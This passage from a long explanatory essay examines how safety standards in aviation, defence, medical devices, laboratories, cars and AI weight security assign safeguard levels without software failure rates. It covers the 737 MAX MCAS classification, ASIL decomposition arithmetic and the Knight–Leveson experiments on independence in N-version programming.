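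Rushby notes that the level A objective makes testing thorough and can also reveal code that nobody asked for or requirements that aren't detailed enough. Engineers write the tests from the requirements but measure their coverage on the code, so either problem can leave code that no test reaches.

No step in this procedure requires a software failure rate. The permitted frequencies in the table get stricter as the levels rise, but the assigned level depends only on severity. The procedure does not establish whether meeting 66 objectives produces software that fails less often than meeting 57 does.

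### Adding the software's control over the hazard

Two programs whose failures could do equal harm may need different amounts of care if a person or another system can step in to stop one of them. The US Department of Defense takes this into account in its system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012). The department ordinarily grades a hazard by severity and probability, but for software it replaces probability with the degree of control the software has. It does so because determining the probability that a software function will fail is "difficult at best" and cannot rely on historical data, since most software is specific to one application.

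An engineer picks a row by how much control the software has and a column by how severe the possible accident is. The number where they meet is the software criticality index, from 1 (the most critical) to 5.

| Control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing can detect the problem and intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
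| Redundant: something else must complete the command, and there are several independent protections | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: the software informs an operator, who need not act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines what safety work the team must do on the software. At index 1, the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it no longer has to analyse the code, and at index 3 it doesn't have to analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no software-specific safety work.

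Software that can fire a weapon by itself, with no way for anyone to stop it, has an index of 1 because an accidental firing could kill. If a person has to complete the firing command and several independent protections could block it, the index is 2, and the team no longer has to analyse the code for safety.

A program manager can decide not to pay for the required work, but must then treat the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 or low for index 4, and seek formal acceptance of that risk. The assigned risk level depends on which work is missing, regardless of how many dangerous bugs the software contains.

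### Setting the probability to one

Makers of medical devices normally assess risk by combining the severity of a harm with its probability. They too lack a failure probability for software, so *IEC 62304* (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2006, amended 2015) sets it to one. The manufacturer assumes that the software has failed and then assesses what could follow, taking into account any protection outside the software.

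Software is in class A if its failure cannot lead to an unacceptable risk once the manufacturer accounts for protections outside the software. If the risk would be unacceptable, the software is in class B when the possible injury is not serious, and in class C when it is serious or fatal. All three classes need documented requirements and system tests. Class B adds, among other things, a documented architecture and tests of how the parts work together, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit of the software.

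Consider a pump that delivers a drug into a vein. If its software fails, the patient may get an overdose. Suppose that half of such overdoses cause serious injury, and that a separate mechanical limiter fails to stop an overdose once in 10,000 times:

- without the limiter: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5
- with the limiter: 1 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

These are chances of serious injury once the software has failed. A chance of 0.5 would clearly be unacceptable, which puts the software in class C. With the limiter, the manufacturer may judge the risk acceptable and put the same software in class A. (The 2006 version was stricter, and would have let a hardware protection lower the class by only one step.)

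Setting the probability of software failure to one deliberately overestimates the risk. If the software fails once in 100,000 uses, the calculated risk is 100,000 times too high. But the manufacturer cannot lower the class by claiming that its programmers are unusually good, and the only probabilities left to estimate are that the limiter fails and that someone is injured, which are more likely to be measurable. The method is weakest when the outside protection is also hard to assess, as when it depends on a nurse noticing that something is wrong.

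### Grading by the pathogen

In a laboratory, the danger usually comes from the material. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health have graded laboratory safeguards since 1984 in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. Its four biosafety levels depend mainly on how serious a disease the microbe causes, how it spreads, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists.

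| Level | Typical microbe | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults, such as harmless strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing and ordinary good practice at an open bench |
| 2 | A moderate hazard, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and a ventilated safety cabinet for work that may create splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | Can cause serious or fatal disease if inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards, and a cabinet or similar containment for all work with live material |
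| 4 | Often fatal, with a high risk of spread through the air in the laboratory or no available treatment, such as Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, in an isolated part of the building |

A laboratory chooses a level by looking up the microbe's properties and considering the work it plans to do. It doesn't have to estimate how many infections or escapes it will have in a year. If a new microbe is closely related to one that needs level 4, the manual requires the laboratory to handle it at level 4 until there is enough evidence to decide whether a lower level would do.

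The World Health Organization (WHO) moved away from fixed levels in the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2020). Earlier editions had sorted microbes into four risk groups and described four biosafety levels, and many people assumed that a microbe in group 3 automatically needed a level 3 laboratory. The WHO considered this a mistake because the risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff. For example, testing a swab for the genes of the virus that causes covid-19 doesn't require growing the virus, so the WHO's covid-19 guidance recommended much stricter containment for culturing, which produces far more live virus, than for routine testing.

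Under the new approach, a laboratory judges how likely its work is to expose someone or release the microbe, and how bad the consequences would be. It combines the two judgements in a table and chooses controls to match. The WHO expects a set of core requirements to be enough for most work. It adds "heightened control measures" for riskier work and reserves maximum containment for a few cases. The WHO also made the change because high-containment laboratories are expensive to build and maintain, and it wanted countries with little money to be able to spend it on the measures that suit their own work.

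This brings back likelihood, judged as "unlikely", "possible" or "likely" rather than measured as a rate. Two laboratories could rate the same experiment differently, which a fixed level for each microbe would prevent. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the WHO has moved from prescribing means to requiring planning, which they recommend for cases like this, where laboratories do very different work with the same microbe. The approach is more demanding for the people who make the assessment. The American manual also calls for laboratories to assess their risks, but it has kept the four levels.

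### Grading by the attacker

The safeguards needed against deliberate theft depend on who is attempting it. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels for an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's controls.

Each level corresponds to an attacker that the developer's security would probably stop. At level 2, the attacker is one skilled person with several weeks and up to $10,000. At level 3, the attacker is something like a criminal group, with ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. At level 5, the attacker is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The RAND team listed 38 ways to steal weights, considered which attackers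 could use each one, and proposed a set of safeguards for each level.

A developer that wants to withstand a criminal group would therefore look up level 3. It would keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems, cut the number of people with access and prepare for theft by an employee. RAND thought that companies could not reach level 5 at the time and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

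The developer can choose a security level without knowing how often anyone will attack. But a level that only "probably" stops an attacker leaves some chance of theft at each attempt, so more attempts mean more expected thefts. If ten groups of the relevant strength each tried once a year with a 10 per cent chance of success, the developer could expect one theft a year while meeting its chosen level.

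### The Boeing 737 MAX

Grading by severity requires predicting what will happen when something fails, rather than how often it will fail, and that prediction can also be wrong. The FAA describes the classification of failure conditions as "necessarily qualitative", and the classification often depends on how pilots will respond. Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-known case of a mistaken classification. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

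The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

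Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, because it expected pilots to recognise the problem quickly and correct it. It classified such an activation as hazardous only in extreme manoeuvres. Boeing later increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but kept the classification for normal flight.

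Classifying the MCAS failure as major allowed it to occur up to 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. The fail-safe rule prohibits a single failure from causing a catastrophic condition but allows it to cause a major one, so Boeing could let MCAS rely on one angle sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. According to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), the classification also meant that Boeing did not have to do the more detailed failure analyses required for a hazardous or catastrophic condition.

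On the Indonesian flight, the sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots raised it, and MCAS pushed it down again because of the same false reading. This happened more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea. The previous day, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser, and landed safely. The severity of the failure therefore depended heavily on how the crew reacted, and Boeing had classified it assuming the crew would react well.

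The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had tested that assumption in the simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, without simulating the sensor failure that could cause the movement. A false angle reading also sets off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the accidents had to deal with these warnings as well as the stabiliser movement, which was the only problem in the tests. The FAA's circular now warns that conditions classified separately as minor or major can be catastrophic in combination.

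Boeing also had evidence that a slow response could be fatal. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Designers had assumed a response time of about four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result. If Boeing had used it to classify the failure, the fail-safe rule would have prohibited relying on one sensor, whatever the sensor's failure rate.

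The Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines and that relying on one sensor had met the certification requirements. The method was therefore partly at fault, although Boeing's silence about the simulator result made this harder for the FAA to notice. The MCAS software also met its requirements, so checking the code against them more thoroughly would not have prevented the crashes.

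Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and to activate only once for each episode of high angle of attack. In 2020, Congress directed the FAA to make manufacturers document failure modes and the pilot response times they assume. Under the 2024 circular, a manufacturer that relies on the crew to make a failure less severe must also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and may not substitute the crew's response for appropriate design. The manufacturer must still judge how late a response to plan for.

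## Dividing safeguard levels among redundant parts

When engineers grade a function by severity, the level applies to the whole function, which usually depends on several parts. A part that can cause the hazard by itself needs the full level. If the hazard occurs only when two parts fail together, standards in several industries let the designer develop one or both to a lower level. The designer then divides the required rigour among the parts, much as a regulator with good data would divide a risk budget, but without using failure rates for the software.

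The designer first has to know which combinations of failures cause the hazard. A minimal cut set is a group of failures that together cause the hazard but would not if any one of them were absent. Suppose a car loses its brakes if the brake controller fails or if both of the pedal's signals are lost. One minimal cut set contains only the controller failure, and the other contains the two lost signals. The controller needs the full safeguard level because its failure alone causes the hazard, but the designer can divide the level between the two signals.

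### Adding levels in cars

Carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A, the lowest, to D, the highest, the reverse of aviation's lettering. Below A is QM (quality management), which calls for ordinary quality management and has no special safety requirements. A hazard's level depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it.

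The carmakers' standard, ISO 26262, lets designers split a level among independent parts, a practice called ASIL decomposition. Azevedo, Parker and colleagues (2014), in *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, explain the rule as a sum in which QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. The levels in each minimal cut set must add up to at least the level of the hazard. Two parts can therefore share level D as D and QM, C and A, or B and B.

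Their example is an electronic brake pedal with two outputs. Either output can go missing or have the wrong value, which makes four possible failures. For illustration, the researchers gave level D to a complete loss of braking and level A to braking by the wrong amount. Three combinations of pedal failures can cause these hazards, and each produces an inequality:

- Both outputs go missing, so the car does not brake: M1 + M2 ≥ 4
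- Output 1 has the wrong value, so the car brakes by the wrong amount: W1 ≥ 1
- Output 1 goes missing and output 2 has the wrong value, with the same result: M1 + W2 ≥ 1

M1 and M2 are the levels for a missing output 1 and a missing output 2, and W1 and W2 are the levels for wrong values. To compare solutions, the researchers assumed that QM costs nothing extra and that levels A to D cost 10, 20, 40 and 50. Five allocations remain after discarding those that raise a level for no benefit:

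| M1 | M2 | W1 | W2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM | D | A | A | 70 |
| A | C | A | QM | 60 |
| **B** | **B** | **A** | **QM** | **50** |
| C | A | A | QM | 60 |
| D | QM | A | QM | 60 |

In the cheapest allocation, the designer guards against each missing output at level B, against a wrong value on output 1 at level A, and against a wrong value on output 2 with ordinary quality management. W2 can be QM in every row but the first because M1 alone satisfies the third inequality.

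The result depends heavily on the assumed costs. Azevedo and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence that the largest jump in cost is from B to C. If every step cost 10, the last four allocations would all tie at 50. The pedal is only one part of their model of the braking of one wheel. The whole model has 30 minimal cut sets and 125 possible allocations, so the team wrote software to list and rank them.

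An equal split can also cost more. *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011) describes a function that starts an electric motor when several sensors give the right combination of readings. Starting the motor by mistake was dangerous only above a certain speed, but the function had level D. The engineers considered separating the safety-related software from the rest on the same processor. The two portions would have shared hardware such as memory, and possibly an operating system, so the engineers would have had to show that nothing they shared could defeat the separation.

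They chose instead to add a small chip, with its own clock and power supply, that cuts off the motor above the threshold speed. They assigned all of level D to the chip, which lowered the main processor to QM. Such a chip costs about a tenth as much as a full microprocessor. Splitting the level into B and B would have required two processors running separately designed software, which Favaro and Piovesan considered too expensive.

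### Two options in aviation

Aviation's guidelines allow less freedom. Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels*, number the levels from E = 0 to A = 4 and give two options for a minimal cut set whose hazard has level k:

- one member at level k or higher, and all the others at k − 2 or higher
- two members at level k − 1 or higher, and all the others at k − 2 or higher

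For a catastrophic failure, where k is 4, the designer can therefore develop one part to level A and the rest to C, or two parts to B and the rest to C. A cut set with only one member must use the first option, so that member needs level A.

Sorokos and colleagues illustrate the rule with four functions, which can all be taken to need level A, and four possible failures. Some failures affect several functions, so each choice limits the next. They assumed costs of 50 for level A, 40 for B, 20 for C, 5 for D and nothing for E. Two allocations tie as the cheapest:

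| Failures that together disable the function | First allocation | Second allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 1 and 2 | A, C | A, A |
| 2 and 3 | C, A | A, C |
| 2, 3 and 4 | C, A, C | A, C, C |
| **Total cost for failures 1 to 4** | **140** | **140** |

Failure 1 can disable a function by itself, so it needs level A. The third function needs either A and C for failures 2 and 3, which costs 70, or B and B, which costs 80. A and C is cheaper, and it doesn't matter which of the two failures gets the A. Failure 4 then needs only level C, and the total cost is 50 + 70 + 20 = 140.

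If these designers could use the automotive sum, they could put failures 2 and 3 at level C and failure 4 at level E, reducing the total to 90. Sorokos and colleagues attribute aviation's stricter rule to the severity of aircraft hazards.

The rule comes from ARP4754A, guidelines that the engineering society SAE published in 2010. In *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*, Beland (2008) presented a draft at an FAA conference and explained some of its limits. Even if the rule allows a lower level for a part, the part must still meet the level for any harm it could cause alone. The overall process of integrating the parts must also remain at level A if the failure would be catastrophic.

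Reviewers of the draft worried that designers might apply the rule repeatedly, replacing a level A part with two at level B and then each of those with two at level C, so that four level C parts would count as level A. Beland, an engineer at Boeing, parodied this as "DALgebra". The draft prevented this by requiring at least one part at level A or two at level B, however many times designers divide a level A function.

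### At most one extra level

The general standard, IEC 61508, starts from the parts and works upwards. Each part has a systematic capability from 1 to 4, a measure of confidence that its developers have dealt with design mistakes well enough for the SIL of the same number. According to *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014), the capability claimed for a group of redundant parts can be at most one level above that of its weakest part, however many parts it has. Two parts with capability 2 can reach capability 3 together, and adding a third such part does not raise the limit. Pairing a part with capability 1 and a part with capability 2 gives at most 2, which the better part already had.

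The designer has to justify even this extra level by analysing common causes of failure. The standard suggests using different methods or types of equipment, and avoiding shared power supplies and maintenance procedures. Microchip's *Rationale* adds that the designer may use the rule only once for each part, so a designer can't get from level 1 to level 3 by combining pairs of pairs.

The three rules differ most when a designer combines many weak parts:

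| | ISO 26262 (cars) | ARP4754A (aviation) | IEC 61508 (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for one cut set | Levels add up to the hazard's level | One part at the full level or two parts one level lower, with no part more than two levels lower | One level above the weakest part |
| Example with two parts | D from B and B | A from B and B | 3 from 2 and 2 |
| Highest level from four parts at the lowest graded level | D, from four As | C, from four Ds | 2, from four 1s |

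All three rules assume that the parts are independent. Four parts at the lowest graded level can together reach the top level under the automotive sum, but they rise by only one level under the other two rules.

### The arithmetic behind the levels

The automotive sum makes sense if each level stands for a tenfold drop in the probability of failure. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a part at level B fails with a probability of 10⁻² and a part at level D with a probability of 10⁻⁴. If two parts at level B fail independently, the chance that both fail is:

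10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁽²⁺²⁾ = 10⁻⁴

Adding levels is then the same as multiplying probabilities. Microchip gives this multiplication as one reason why splitting a requirement among independent channels works.

The way carmakers set levels also suggests a factor of ten between levels. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* reports that adjacent exposure classes differ by an order of magnitude, as do adjacent classes for how easily a driver can control the hazard. In the grid that Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces, moving up one class generally raises the ASIL by one level. But these classes describe roads and drivers, so they are no evidence that software developed to the next level fails a tenth as often. *Decomposition Scheme in Automotive Hazard Analysis* (2009) observes that standards had until then presented such concepts "without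 any justification".

Even if a level did mean a factor of ten, multiplying would be correct only for independent failures. Suppose a tenth of each part's failures come from a cause that disables both parts:

- shared failures: 0.1 × 10⁻² = 10⁻³
- separate failures that happen to coincide: (0.9 × 10⁻²)² ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁵
- total: about 1.1 × 10⁻³

The pair fails about eleven times as often as the multiplication predicted. It therefore reaches level C on this scale instead of D, even though nine-tenths of each part's failures are independent of the other's.

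The error from assuming independence is larger for better parts. If each part fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴ and a tenth of failures are still shared, the pair fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the 10⁻⁸ that independence would give. A third part does not help if the shared cause disables it too. With a tenth of failures shared, redundancy therefore reduces the failure probability by roughly a factor of ten, however good the parts are and however many the designer adds. This matches the single extra level that IEC 61508 allows, because SILs are also a factor of ten apart. If half the failures were shared, redundancy would reduce the failure probability by only a factor of two, and one extra level would overstate the benefit.

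### Separately written programs

For software, the shared fraction depends on whether different programmers make mistakes that show up on the same inputs. In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, a vote among them should be far more reliable than any one program.

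Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this by having students at two American universities separately write 27 programs that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests.

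Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can be false after rounding. More than one programmer missed a case when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The programs that failed together came from both universities, so similar teaching at one university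 cannot explain the pattern.

Knight and Leveson later reported that three programs voting together failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with about 700 for a single program. The programs' individual failure rates imply that a group of three would have failed on only about one input in a million if the programs had failed independently. Redundancy therefore still reduced failures, but about 18-fold instead of more than 600-fold. If one level meant a factor of ten, this reduction would be worth slightly more than one level, compared with nearly three for independent programs.

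Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading proponent of the technique, and three of his former students argued that the experiment was not a fair test because the student programmers had followed no common development standard, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

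In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that this count of identical faults did not test independence. Voting fails when a majority of the programs fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. Many of the faults that caused joint failures in their experiment looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments for which failure rates were available.

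The strongest support for the critics came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs, whose developers had used a method closely related to theirs. The researchers, who included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. On average, single programs failed on 0.6 per cent of inputs and groups of three on 0.02 per cent. If the programs had been equally reliable and had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about 0.01 per cent. This departure from independence was much smaller than in the first experiment, where groups of three failed roughly 40 times as often as independence implied. A designer could not safely use either result to estimate the shared fraction for a different program.

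Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works. They had tested one problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines. The critics could still be right that a better process would make joint failures rarer, but at the time of the reply no controlled experiment had shown this. Cheap AI-written code has since revived interest in the technique, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions written by language models.

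### Why testing cannot establish independence

Butler and Finelli showed how much a reliability claim can depend on assuming independence. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, and the system fails if any two of them fail together. If the versions fail independently, the system's chance of failure is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run per second. Without the assumption of independence, the same three failure rates allow an hourly chance of failure anywhere from zero to about 10⁻², which is a million times higher than the independent figure.

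Testing the versions together does not resolve this for very reliable systems. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Suppose the true rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. A hundred years of testing (about 876,000 hours) would then produce an average of only 0.09 joint failures. Testers would probably see none and might conclude that the versions failed independently, although the system was failing about a thousand times as often as they believed.

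Experiments can therefore show that programs which fail fairly often do not fail independently, but they cannot establish independence for the most reliable programs. Directly confirming a very low rate of joint failures would take testers as long as confirming the same rate for a single program.

For this reason, standards call for an argument based on the design. Aviation's draft guidelines distinguished functional independence, where the parts have different functions and requirements, from design independence, where they have different designs and, for example, different programming languages or tools. Having one did not imply the other. Two teams could write very different programs from the same mistaken requirement, and Boeing's classification of MCAS suggests that this can happen. Physical separation did not affect the assigned level, because separated parts can still share a bug.

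### Splitting a level without independent parts

Sari and Reuss (2019) explain in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* that if the parts of a car are not sufficiently independent, each one keeps the original ASIL. A 2012 paper by Ward and Crozier, quoted by sakurai (2020) in *「ASIL」分解の誤解* ("Misunderstandings of 'ASIL' decomposition"), describes a common mistake. A team with a level D safety goal asks how to meet it with level B parts, without checking whether the architecture makes the parts independent. According to sakurai, this mistake is also common in Japan.

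Another post on the FS Micro blog discusses an example in which designers split a steering requirement between the front and rear wheels. If the front wheels jammed at full left lock, the rear wheels could not steer the car properly, so neither half meets the requirement by itself. Both halves also depend on the same control unit. The designers had divided the mechanism, but the standard calls for two redundant requirements, each sufficient to achieve the safety goal.

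The same post warns against squaring failure rates. Suppose two parts each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and nobody repairs either during a life of 10,000 hours. Multiplying the rates gives 10⁻¹⁰ per hour squared, which is not a failure rate. Each part has roughly a 10 per cent chance of failing during its life, and the chance that both fail is about 1 per cent, which averages 10⁻⁶ per hour. Reading the squared figure as a rate per hour would make the system look 10,000 times safer than it is, even if the parts were independent.

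In *HFT and systematic capability in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*, Ricque (2013) criticised a clause for the process industry that gave two capability 2 devices the same credit as capability 3. High-SIL systems often need two devices anyway, so that the function still works if one breaks. A designer could then use that same redundancy to justify a less rigorous development process for both devices. Ricque asked why anyone would buy capability 3 equipment for a SIL 3 function under this rule, and suggested requiring an additional device or making the two devices different.

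Kenexis' *Systematic Safety Integrity* reports that the 2016 edition of the process industry's standard defines systematic capability but bases no requirements on it. It also reports that the standard favours qualitative judgement for systematic failures. Kenexis, which sells software for managing safety systems, doubts that using different devices makes such failures unlikely.

### A division of work inside one system

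Dividing levels is practical because the designer can see how the parts of one system fit together. In the motor example, the engineers knew which failures could start the motor, could add a chip to stop it, and could move all of level D to that chip. A carmaker can also give a supplier a level for one component, and the supplier can divide it again among that component's parts. Azevedo and colleagues designed their software for this kind of use, where each supplier works towards a level derived from an analysis of the whole system.

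The division applies only to work against systematic failures. Favaro and Piovesan point out that when level D is split into B and B, both parts must still meet the numerical targets for random hardware failures at level D. For IEC 61508 systems, Reeve describes a separate calculation in which the designer adds the failure probabilities of the sensors, the logic and the final equipment, such as a valve, and checks that the sum is within the limit for the required SIL. A designer can therefore divide a numerical target for hardware failures and use levels to divide the work against design mistakes in the same system.

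The levels have no equivalent of that final sum. In the braking model, a complete loss of braking has 19 minimal cut sets, and each must reach level D separately. If level D meant a probability of 10⁻⁴, every cut set could pass even with a total probability of almost 2 × 10⁻³. A design with 190 cut sets would also pass if each one reached level D. Like aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ for each failure condition, the rule applies to each route to the hazard but doesn't limit the number of routes.

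## What meeting a safeguard level shows about the failure rate

Carmakers add safeguard levels as if each level cut the chance of failure tenfold. If that were true, a regulator could convert every level into a failure rate and compare the total with a risk budget. Aviation's software guidelines rule out this conversion, but the general standard, IEC 61508, pairs each level with a range of failure rates.

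### Two standards on what a level means

DO-178C, the current version of aviation's software guidelines, has 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C and 26 for D. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes DO-178C's warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". A manufacturer therefore can't enter a failure rate for level A software in the calculation that combines hardware failure rates. DO-178C also offers no method for predicting reliability from development data such as defect counts, on the grounds that the available methods did not give trustworthy results.

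Some companies convert development levels into probabilities anyway. In 2016, EASA proposed adding the levels to its table of permitted failure frequencies, with a note that the levels and the probabilities do not correspond. EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017) includes a comment from the University of York supporting the note. The commenter wrote that companies often asked how much their development work counted towards their probability target, and then tried to equate a level with a probability, which the commenter called "theoretically and practically incorrect". EASA's position was that the objective "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, namely level A. Airbus objected to treating a development level as a safety objective, and Boeing feared that the new wording would suggest that levels and probabilities correspond, despite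 the note. EASA withdrew the proposal as too controversial for a routine update.

IEC 61508 gives these ranges for a whole safety function:

| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free demands for existing software, at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 460 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 4,600 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 46,000 |
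| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 460,000 |

The last column comes from an advisory annex on software with a history of use. The column is stricter than necessary, because 460,000 demands without a failure would demonstrate the bottom of the SIL 4 range, and a tenth as many would demonstrate the top. A developer of new software has no such history and works from lists of recommended techniques, which get longer and more demanding as the level rises.

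EN 50128, the railway version of the standard, calls for the same software measures at SIL 3 as at SIL 4, and the same at SIL 1 as at SIL 2. Two programs can therefore go through identical development but serve functions whose permitted failure rates differ by a factor of ten.

### Techniques without measured effects

Critics of safety integrity levels (SILs) object mainly to inferring a failure rate from the techniques used. *Software SILs*, an article in the newsletter of the SCSC, a British club for safety engineers, finds "no technical basis" for linking the recommended techniques to the failure rate a SIL implies. Any such link could hold only on average, so a project might follow every recommendation and still miss the range. The article calls it an abuse of the standard to claim the rate on the basis of compliance alone. Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety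 Integrity Levels*, partly blames the standards, which derive the levels in different ways and never explain the concept satisfactorily.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, agree that there is no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions will keep failures below a given rate. They add that even a reliable count of the remaining faults would not provide that basis, because a program with one fault that shows up every day fails more often than one with fifty faults that each show up once a century.

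Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, goes further, stating that nobody has demonstrated a reliable correlation between following a development-process model and the quality of the product. He thinks better of mathematical methods, which demonstrably eliminate whole classes of error, but he does not think they can support claims of extremely low failure rates either. *Software Safety Arguments* similarly objects that, with both SILs and DALs, it is often impossible to tell, even during operation, whether the software is as safe as it needs to be. It proposes arguing from evidence about the finished product instead of the process.

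Defenders of IEC 61508 reply that the critics have misread it. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor explains that the standard deliberately grades software by systematic capability and assigns no probability to systematic failures.

This reply answers the objection that the standard guarantees a failure rate for software, but it also means that the figure for the whole function omits software failures. Suppose the hardware of a SIL 3 function has a calculated failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the software has the matching capability. The engineer reports 4 × 10⁻⁸ whatever the software's actual failure rate, and this is within the limit of 10⁻⁷. If the software causes a dangerous failure once in a million hours, the function fails about 26 times as often as reported and about ten times as often as SIL 3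 allows.

Field data could in principle show whether SIL 4 units meet the SIL 4 failure-rate limit, at least in railway signalling, where thousands are in service. Demonstrating the limit at 95 per cent confidence takes about 34,000 unit-years without a failure, which 5,000 units would accumulate in seven years. But the units are of many different designs, and Short said in a talk that the scarcity of data on systematic failures was a major obstacle. He also questioned whether a single rate of systematic failure means anything for a large population of disparate products.

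### The chance that software has no faults

A more promising way to get from a level to a risk starts with the checks for mistakes that make up most of the work a level requires. Passing them might justify more confidence that the software has no dangerous mistakes at all, and software without faults never fails, however long it runs.

Let p be the probability that a program has no fault capable of causing the failure in question, and let q be its chance of failing on each demand if it does have one. If the demands are independent, the chance that the program gets through n of them without failing is:

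p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. If a faulty program would fail once in 10,000 demands, the chances of getting through without a failure are:

| Number of demands | p = 0 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 93.7% | 99.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 90.0% | 99.0% |

If the program has no chance of being fault-free, it will almost certainly fail within 100,000 demands. If p, the probability that it is fault-free, is 0.9, its chance of never failing stays at 90 per cent or more even over a billion demands. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that this could save a lot of testing. To be 90 per cent sure from the failure rate alone that the program will survive 10,000 demands, an assessor would have to know that the rate is no higher than about one in 100,000. Showing that at 95 per cent confidence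 takes about 300,000 test demands without a failure.

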